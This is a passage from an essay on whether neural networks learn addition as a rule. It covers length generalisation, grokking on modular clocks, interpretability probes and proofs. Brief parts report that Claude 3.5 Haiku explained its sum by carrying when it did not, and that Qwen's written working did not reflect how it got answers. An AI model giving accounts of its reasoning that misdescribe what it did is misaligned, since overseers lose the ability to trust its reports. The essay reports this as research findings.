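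0.90^7 ≈ 48% for Qwen, and 0.82^7 ≈ 25% for Llama.

Qwen's 39% is a little lower than predicted, but the prediction is rough. With only 100 sums, a five-digit score of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 94%, and so with a 35-digit score between about 26% and 67%. A constant error rate per digit could therefore explain Qwen's result, but not Llama's. Even if Llama's true five-digit rate was only 73%, it should have got about 11 of the hundred longest sums right, and the chance of getting none, as it did, would be less than one in 100,000. Its error rate per digit must have risen as the sums got longer.

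*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers one candidate. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word after another while the models kept a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time, but the accuracy of even the best, again Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes this record contained, the more the model made afterwards, so its errors weren't independent.

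This could account for Llama's zero, though nobody has tested this explanation on that task. The prompt may also have contributed. Barman and colleagues report that, for every model except Qwen3-32B, the written procedure did worse than the better of two ordinary prompts at every length but one. Llama must therefore have got some 35-digit sums right without the procedure. Its zero shows only that it couldn't add in the procedure's format.

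Qwen's written steps make it very doubtful that it was following the rule and making occasional slips. According to the main text of the preprint, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. An appendix reports no correct records at all, even with more lenient scoring. The two statements seem to conflict, but either way most of the correct answers came with incorrect working.

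Qwen removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of the steps but wrote the correct carry in only 49.4%, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the answer, finished with a state that implied a total of 100,000, and then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the total implied by its final state.

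Qwen evidently got its answers in some other way. But writing out the useless record may still have helped, since Qwen scored only 26% at 35 digits when asked for the answer alone, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own words. Perhaps copying out the numbers, one digit shorter each time, made them easier to line up. We can't tell from a curve consistent with a steady rate of slips which steps they occurred in, or whether the model was taking the steps it wrote down.

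### From 20 digits to 100

Other researchers have had far more success with addition. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and the best of them got 99% of sums right with numbers of up to 100 digits. Each network trained for one day on a single graphics card. As in Barman and colleagues' experiments, an answer with one wrong digit counted as wrong.

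McLeish and colleagues thought the hard part of addition for a transformer was keeping track of where each digit belongs, not the adding. People keep track by writing one number under the other. McLeish and colleagues wrote every number with its last digit first and gave each digit a label for its column, so that the ones digits of both numbers and of the answer had the same label. They called these labels *Abacus Embeddings*, and the labelled version of Qwen3-0.6B is based on the same idea.

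A label for column 50 is useless if it never appears in training, and with 20-digit numbers it ordinarily wouldn't. So during training the researchers started the labels at a random point between 1 and 100. The ones digits might have label 1 in one batch of sums and label 73 in another. By the end of training, the network had used every label up to about 120, though never more than about 20 of them in one number. In testing, the labels started from 1, so a 100-digit sum used labels that had already appeared in training.

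The random starting points probably also train the network to work every column in the same way, which is what distinguished the woman from someone who stops at column four billion. If the ones column can have any label, a network that treats column 73 differently from column 1 will make mistakes in training.

McLeish and colleagues improved the results further by changing how the network was built. A standard transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. They reused layers, so that the same weights acted on the numbers several times, and fed the original addition problem back in at each layer. Together, these changes raised accuracy beyond the training range from 92.9% to 99.1%.

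The labels also explain why the networks' success stops at numbers of about 120 digits, which is roughly where the trained labels run out. McLeish and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the networks can't go beyond the positions covered in training. Engineers can raise the limit by training with a wider range of starting points, but any network of this kind still has one, like the network with 1,000 stored positions.

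The labels give the networks a useful bias, which any learner needs, but they contain no information about how to carry. If a network trained only on 20-digit numbers carries correctly in column 90, it must have learned how to carry from the shorter sums.

### The same sums, different results

Networks trained on the same kinds of sums can perform very differently on longer ones. McLeish and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained several transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, while at least one got every 90-digit sum wrong. This illustrates the underdetermination discussed in the last section, since the training sums fitted both continuations and chance helped decide which one each network learned.

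Learning related tasks can also help a network add longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers that learned only to add, with the digits in reverse order, failed on numbers longer than those in their training. Transformers that also learned related tasks with longer inputs could add longer numbers, even though their training sums were no longer. Again, the results varied noticeably with the random starting point. More training may help as well. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), which studied a different kind of system, longer training went with better length generalisation in both addition and multiplication. McLeish and colleagues used 20 million sums, 400 times as many as Barman and colleagues.

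In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer tends to extend a task beyond its training lengths if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L contains only operations that transformers can carry out easily. Addition in its usual form is awkward to write in RASP-L, partly because the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts at the far right. It becomes much easier if the digits have labels or the answer is written from right to left, and the same changes help transformers in practice. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers struggle to extend even binary addition unless something marks the columns.

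In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised learner, which always chooses the simplest transformer (by a particular measure) that fits its examples. For some tasks, this learner will get longer inputs right once its training inputs are long enough. But as with learning in the limit, it can't tell from its examples when they are long enough. Real training also might not find the transformer that the idealised learner would choose.

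Engineers can also train a network on the steps of a calculation as well as its answers. In 2024, Kaiying Hou and colleagues suggested breaking a calculation into small local changes, like those of a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Barman and colleagues tried something close to this on a simpler task than addition. Their networks read lists of up to 40 numbers and had to output, after each number, whether all the numbers so far were positive. They trained one group of networks on only the answers. They trained the other to also write down the previous answer, the new number and the new answer at every step. The second group stayed accurate on longer lists, but its accuracy eventually collapsed too.

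That task needs only one bit of memory, because once a negative number appears the answer is "no" for the rest of the list. Complexity therefore probably doesn't explain the failure. Something about the length itself, such as the difficulty of tracking position in a long text, must have caused it.

### Larger models and calculators

The models in everyday use are much larger than any of these, and many can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models of summer 2025, on 100 random sums at each length from one digit to 100. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better.

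Bie and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds, both of which people make too. In some, the model shifted one number sideways and added the wrong digits together. In the others, it got a carry wrong in a column whose digits added up to 9 or 10, where a difference of 1 decides whether to carry. The two kinds accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's.

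Unlike people, GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software splits a long number into tokens of three digits, with a shorter token at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three, and the shorter tokens seem to cause errors. GPT-5 may still be following the rule for addition, even though nothing in that rule makes 60 digits easier than 59. A person copying numbers from paper with printed groups of three might also misplace digits when the last group is incomplete, and we wouldn't say that she had failed to learn addition.

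Bie and colleagues found that models often make carrying mistakes at a steady rate. They picked sums with exactly 15 columns where the carry was close, and counted how many of those columns a model got right before its first mistake. The counts were near what one would expect if the model had the same chance of error at each of those columns. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They tested five models, without outside tools, on repetitive tasks including addition. A constant error rate did not fit any of their 19 curves of accuracy against length, because accuracy stayed high for a while and then fell faster than a constant rate would allow.

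Both findings can be true. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed at 15, so their test shows that the rate of mistakes is roughly constant *within* a sum of a given difficulty. The rate could still be higher in longer sums, and shifted numbers could also become more common with length. Hou and colleagues offer a statistical model in which errors at different positions influence each other, but they say the cause remains open.

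Extra reasoning makes a large difference. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right at its maximum reasoning setting and 76.6% at its minimum, though the test scored only the first 15 significant digits. Sinha and colleagues found that models which reason before answering were no longer thrown off by their earlier mistakes, and that GPT-5 could keep a running total for more than 2,100 steps with at least a 50% chance of making no mistakes. If its error rate were constant, it would be about one in 3,000 steps, a third of the woman's rate in the first version of her long sums.

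Newer models still fail at some simple repetitive tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count the items in a long list. Past a certain length, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too small, such as 197 for 297, even though it typically reasoned for 1,800 tokens first. The mistake is regular enough to look like a different rule, but it also looks like a person losing track of the hundreds while counting aloud.

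Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run computer code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum and was far more accurate than any of the others. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. Python can add whole numbers of any length that fit in the computer's memory, so the model's own trouble with carrying no longer matters.

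But a model that uses a calculator still has to give it the right numbers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba networks to add two five-digit numbers by writing a single command to a calculator. They did this perfectly with five digits but almost never with longer numbers. A calculator gives the right total for whatever numbers it receives, so the networks must have written the command incorrectly. They had learned to copy five-digit numbers but could rarely copy longer ones. The paper reports that tools can help such networks handle much longer inputs, but its main method lets the network consult an external memory over many small steps.

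Breaking the work up has also helped larger models. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, an old method for fingerprinting a file, in 196 dependent tool calls. A single mistake would normally ruin the result. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by repeating each small operation and taking the most common answer. The woman did the same when she worked each column three times before moving on.

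If a model with a calculator gets a 10,000-digit sum right, it's fair to say the two together can add numbers of that length. People also use paper and calculators, and we had to allow the woman a million pages for her longest sums. But the weights then determine only that the model recognises an addition problem and copies the digits correctly, while the adding is done by a calculator that people designed for it.

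### Do these failures show that no rule was learned?

Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should keep working on numbers longer than those it was trained on, or at least get worse gradually as memory and precision run short. They take a sudden collapse in performance as a sign that the model has learned regularities tied to the training range.

Failure on long sums can't establish this conclusion, because people fail on them too. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, point out that linguists credit people with an unlimited capacity to understand sentences only after setting aside the limits of memory, attention and lifespan. Few people could add two 35-digit numbers without paper, and the plain networks had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. If we ignore these limits when we say that a person has learned to add,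 we need a reason to count them against a network.

The *position* of the failure is better evidence. A person who has practised sums of up to 30 digits doesn't collapse at 33. She gets slower and makes more mistakes, but her limits come from her memory and patience, not from the length of the sums she practised. Lucie's accuracy collapsed almost exactly where its training examples ended. It's hard to see why that would happen if Lucie were repeating one step for each column and had only reached a limit comparable to a person's.

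A defender of the network could answer that it did learn the step but couldn't find the right digits to apply it to. A pupil could have the same problem if she had only used squared paper with 30 columns, each in its own colour, and matched colours to see which digits go together. On paper with 33 columns, three of them in colours she has never seen, she may well get the sum wrong even though she knows how to add digits and carry, because she doesn't know how to line up this sum.

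McLeish and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible, since labels that help only with lining up the digits extended their networks' addition from 20 digits to 100. But the results don't prove it for Lucie. The researchers trained their networks with the labels from the start, so they made different networks instead of removing the obstacle from one that had failed. Boghossian made the same complaint about the enlarged brain. A more direct test would repair only the way a failed network finds the digits, leave the part that adds them unchanged, and check whether it then got longer sums right.

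Taken as a whole, the plain networks don't compute addition much beyond their training range, and their mistakes there aren't the steady slips of an otherwise reliable adder. But some part of each network may still carry out a step that would work in any column, so the experiments don't show that the networks learned no rule. The larger models decline over dozens of digits and make recognisable mistakes in carrying and alignment, so it is more natural to say that they add badly. Even then, Qwen's written steps give us reason not to assume that a model adds by the method it describes.

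### What would a perfect score establish?

Suppose a network gets all of 10,000 random 100-digit sums right. We can then be about 95% confident that it fails on no more than three in 10,000 sums of that kind. Its answers also rule out every quus-like rule that switches to answering 5 at some length below 100 digits.

The 10,000 random sums don't rule out all the odd rules that apply to shorter sums. In 99,999 + 1, the carry from the ones column passes through every other column. For a carry to pass through 20 columns in a row, the two digits in each column must add up to 9, which happens by chance in one column out of ten. The chance that any of the 10,000 sums contains such a run is less than one in a hundred trillion, so a network that lost every carry after 20 columns would almost certainly get a perfect score. A careful tester would include some long runs of carries, but only because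 she already knows how addition works and where it tends to go wrong.

The sums still stop at 100 digits. If the network passes at 1,000, the sceptic can move his threshold to 1,001, and he can do the same after any finite number of correct answers.

We can still learn something about *how* a network gets its answers from a good test. Russin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with only ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker might understand the sentences by knowing the 20 words, while another might have learned each sentence separately. They agree about every sentence, but Evans thought we could tell them apart by teaching them a new name in one sentence. The first speaker should then also understand the name when it is combined with the other nine predicates.

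Engineers could do the same with sums. They could teach a network a new sign for 7, using it only in the ones column of short sums, and then test the sign in the other columns of longer sums. If the network handled the sign correctly everywhere, it would be much harder to believe that it had learned each column separately. If it also correctly added numbers several times longer than any in its training, we would have good reason to think that it repeats a single step.

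That would be evidence of the kind we have about the woman, whose steps don't depend on which column she is in. It would probably be weaker, though, because a transformer with column labels receives different numbers for column 12 and column 112. Its weights might ignore the difference, or they might do something new at a column no one has tried. More sums could reveal such a change only if they reached that column, but we can already examine the weights that would produce it.

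## Can the inside of a network show which rule it has learned?

Suppose one network works every column of a sum in the same way, and another changes its method at column 120. They may give the same answers on shorter sums, but their weights must differ, because something in the second network must detect column 120. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's weights and the intermediate numbers it calculates to work out what procedure it follows. If they succeed, the procedure might exclude some rules that are consistent with the network's answers.

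### A clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of this kind. They trained a small transformer to add hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network trained on about 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or 30%. More than 10^18,000 different tables of answers fit those examples.

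The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network was adding. We can picture its method as a set of dials, each with one hand. On a dial with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the hand k/113 of a full turn. The network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If w = 2πk/113, the procedure on each dial is:

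1. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of the hand's tip, and represents b in the same way.
2. It combines the two turns into one, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, it turns the hand back by c and measures how close the hand is to its starting point:

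   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The last quantity is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Millière and Buckner describe the right answer as exactly undoing the rotation. The network adds the results from the five dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one dial, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. On the first dial, the right answer scores 1, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 because it leaves the hand only 1/113 of a turn from its starting point. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 on the second dial. If all five dials count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals about 1.4.

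A pattern found in a network can play no part in its calculations, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network. For 433 of its 512 neurons (units that each calculate one intermediate number), they replaced each output with a value from a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its loss rose sharply. When they kept those five and removed nearly everything else, the loss fell by 70%. They also removed the ten components that carry the sines and cosines for the five dials. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

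Anyone could have checked all 12,769 answers without opening the network, but its mechanism shows that it doesn't look up each answer separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this to show that the network went from memorising the answers to learning the principle behind the table.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the dials also show that the procedure formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the examples, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. Its memorised answers were interfering, and they faded later because the training penalised large weights. For part of the training, then, someone who looked only at the network's answers would say that it hadn't learned the rule yet, but someone who looked inside would find much of the machinery for clock addition and might say that the network had largely learned the rule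 but something was getting in the way.

This account is limited because training fixed the hand positions for each of the 113 numbers separately, and the network has no formula for finding the positions of any other number. If engineers added a symbol for 113, they would have to choose its positions themselves. Nothing in the weights requires them to give it the same positions as 0, though that is the obvious choice.

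### The same answers by another route

Networks can add hours correctly in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add hours on a 59-hour clock. Some used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others used the Pizza method, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between the two being added.

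A clock face shows how this works. On it, 11 + 3 and 12 + 2 both make 2. The midpoint between 11 and 3 is on the straight line from 1 to 7, and so is the midpoint between 12 and 2. Each total has its own line, so the network can find the total by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

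No two hours on a 59-hour clock are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are, and the Pizza gives the right answer a lower score on these pairs. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in one of their networks. When they cut that network down to its three main circles, it got 91.4% of sums right, while a Clock network with three circles still got them all right. The complete Pizza network also made no mistakes, because its other circles covered the pairs that these three handled badly.

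Which method a network used depended on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism (the part that moves information between positions in the text), while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every test sum right arranged the numbers in circles.

These networks use different procedures, but it seems better to say that they all follow the same rule, adding hours, just as someone with an abacus and someone with a pencil can both add. They would be following different rules if a rule were the same thing as a procedure. The difference in procedure matters if somebody damages or extends the networks, since they may then get different sums wrong.

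The number of procedures we count also depends on how we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various circuits share one more abstract algorithm. Multiplication on a clock is a clearer example, because networks that learned it seemed to use nearly every frequency, in no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a pattern by treating each number as a power of some fixed number, so that multiplying numbers means adding exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are described this way, the network is again using a few dials. So a network that appears to have no simple rule may have one that nobody has looked for.

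### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths that run side by side. One estimates the total at around 92. The other handles the last digits, and includes a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, these results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

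The woman would have added 6 and 9, written 5 and carried 1, but the researchers found no such sequence in the model. When they asked the model how it had got its answer, its reply described carrying the 1. They think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process.

The model has evidently learned something more general than a list of sums, because its component for 6 and 9 also responds when there is no plus sign. It responds when the model predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements, or the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, which is 36 plus a year ending in 9. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

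In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four other language models and found many more parallel paths. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others may respond because 226 is even. Each slightly raises the scores of some answers, and together they favour 158. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They found that about 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers were enough to get the answers right, and they matched 91% of these neurons to a pattern a person would recognise. When they disabled the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

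The woman also relies on 200 memorised cases, but she applies them to one column after another, and each column affects the next only through the carry. The heuristics respond to whole numbers at once, and the model adds up their effects.

The two methods should behave differently on new inputs. For a longer sum, the woman only has to repeat her step more times. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers in the millions, so the model would need new heuristics for those. A bag of heuristics should therefore work well where training produced many of them and poorly beyond that, much as the plain networks did poorly on sums a few digits longer than their training examples.

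A mistake can fit more than one explanation of how a model adds. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, but a model that estimates the total too low could also get 85. An answer of 105 would be more revealing. It could easily come from a high estimate, but a person adding in columns would have to carry 2 to get it, which never happens with two numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that the model adds each column correctly, so it interprets a digit that is 1 too low as a missed carry and a digit that is 1 too high as an invented one. Without that assumption, many of the apparent carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues counted could be poor estimates.

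Researchers disagree about whether language models use a single procedure for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add them with a version of the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features of this sort are only part of the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they looked for patterns people would recognise, and that their models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might calculate more like a person working on paper.

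### A digit that became readable

Researchers often look for one quantity inside a network without tracing the whole procedure. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the quantity from the network's intermediate numbers. Barman and colleagues probed the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B from their addition tests, the plain one and the one trained with extra numerical information.

Just before either version answered, the probes could read the last digit of each number being added. But they read the last digit of the *sum* correctly only 12.7% of the time in the plain version and 84.8% of the time in the second, compared with about 10% for guessing. The second version still failed on most sums whose numbers were just one or two digits longer than those in its training examples.

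Barman and colleagues conclude that better internal access to numerical information isn't enough for a model to extend addition reliably. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show where the longer sums went wrong. The probes used numbers below 1,000, while the model failed on sums of numbers with 16 to 19 digits. At that length, the last digit may no longer have been readable, or it may have been readable while the model got other digits wrong.

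The low figure is also hard to interpret, because the plain version was usually right within its training range and so must have worked out the last digit at some point. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that a standard probe could read a digit copied from the question only 12% to 27% of the time. A better probe, trained on sets of questions that differed only in that digit, showed that the digit was there, with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the models. The paper didn't test digits that a language model has to calculate, but its result is a good reason not to treat 12.7% as proof that the last digit was absent.

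A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself either. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes could read some remainders even from networks with random weights, because those remainders depended almost entirely on the last digit of the input. A network may also contain a readable quantity that it doesn't use to produce its answer, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence for their dials, because removing the dials made the network fail.

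### Could another explanation pass the same tests?

The sceptic can ask the same question about procedures that he asked about rules. If researchers say that a network follows a certain procedure, what makes it true that the network follows that procedure rather than another that also fits all their measurements?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this philosophical worry on networks small enough to examine every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to work this out. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

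Méloux and colleagues searched the network for two candidate algorithms for XOR. To test each one, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its intermediate values with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places. The researchers also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then tried to interpret what those parts did. They found many such parts, and more than one valid interpretation of each.

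Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more extreme result in 2025. If researchers may match a network's internal states to an algorithm's steps in any way, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. Even networks with random weights can pass the test. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple matches, but researchers then have to say which matches are simple and why simplicity should count.

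These results help the sceptic less than they may seem to. Méloux's rival explanations all give the same four answers for XOR and differ only in their accounts of how the network reaches them. The sceptic needs explanations that predict different answers, but if two explanations differ on an input that the network accepts, engineers can run the network on that input and see which is wrong.

His position is stronger for inputs that are too numerous or too long to run. If two explanations fit every test up to column 100 but disagree about column 120, we can't tell from the tests which to believe. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to let people predict and control the network. By this standard, a network can have several good explanations. But even if they all predict correctly up to column 100, none of them is guaranteed to be right about column 120.

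### What a proof can secure

Engineers can prove that some networks give only right answers. The simplest method is to run every input. If the network that adds on a 113-hour clock gets all 12,769 sums right, its behaviour doesn't fit any quus-like rule that gives a different answer to even one of them. This proof doesn't require understanding the dials.

Checking every pair soon becomes impractical for larger numbers, since there are a trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how a small model added six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger model, and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both tasks. This suggests that engineers might be able to study a circuit once and reuse it, although training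 can change the copied circuit.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that made more use of the network's mechanism needed fewer calculations, but they tended to guarantee a lower minimum accuracy. This is because a real network only approximates the procedure that researchers describe, and a proof has to allow for the worst combined effect of the leftover errors. Wilson Wu and colleagues have since used the approach on networks that learn to combine permutations.

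Méloux's results are no objection to such a proof, because it doesn't depend on the explanation being unique. If an account of the mechanism leads to a valid proof, the guarantee holds even if a different account would also have led to one.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in the theorem, and it holds only if the computer carries out the calculation as the proof assumes. The person writing the proof also chooses the standard the outputs must meet. If she writes "a + b" in the theorem, the proof can show that the network gives sums, but not that it ought to give them.

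However, checking finitely many cases can sometimes show that a machine will be right in infinitely many. The adding machine discussed earlier takes one column at a time and stores only whether it carried a 1. An engineer can check all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and confirm that the machine starts without a carry and writes down any carry left at the end. If the digits and carry are right after one column, they will be right after the next, so the machine will correctly add numbers of any length as long as it doesn't break. For a transformer with column labels, the engineer would also have to show that its step works for every label.

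### Does the mechanism fix the rule?

Suppose engineers train a network on the whole addition table for the 113-hour clock but change one answer, entering 68 + 57 as 5 instead of 12. Inside the network, they might find the usual dials and a few extra neurons that recognise this pair and override the dials. If they disable those neurons, the network answers 12.

This is the best case for thinking that a mechanism fixes a rule. Kripke's sceptic relies on the possibility of an exception that nobody has come across. In a network, an exception to the general procedure has to come from something in the weights or the program, and researchers can look for it. If they understand the whole mechanism and find nothing that could produce an exception, they can rule one out for a sum they haven't tested, without knowing what anybody meant by "+".

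Researchers are far from understanding language models this well. In the main model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on simple arithmetic. The remaining 4% could easily include an exception that affected one sum in a million.

But even a complete account wouldn't show whether the extra neurons are a fault, because that depends on which table the engineers wanted. The altered table is also a function, and the network computes it without error. The dials handle 12,768 of the sums, but it isn't clear why that should make theirs the real rule and the remaining answer wrong.

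A network's mechanism can settle what it will answer, even on inputs nobody has checked, and this excludes many of the rival rules the sceptic proposes. But it fixes the rule only in the sense that it determines which function the network computes on the inputs it can take. If neurologists could study the woman this closely, they might confirm that nothing in her brain counts columns and switches to another method at column four billion. They would still need another reason to call it a mistake when she forgets to carry.
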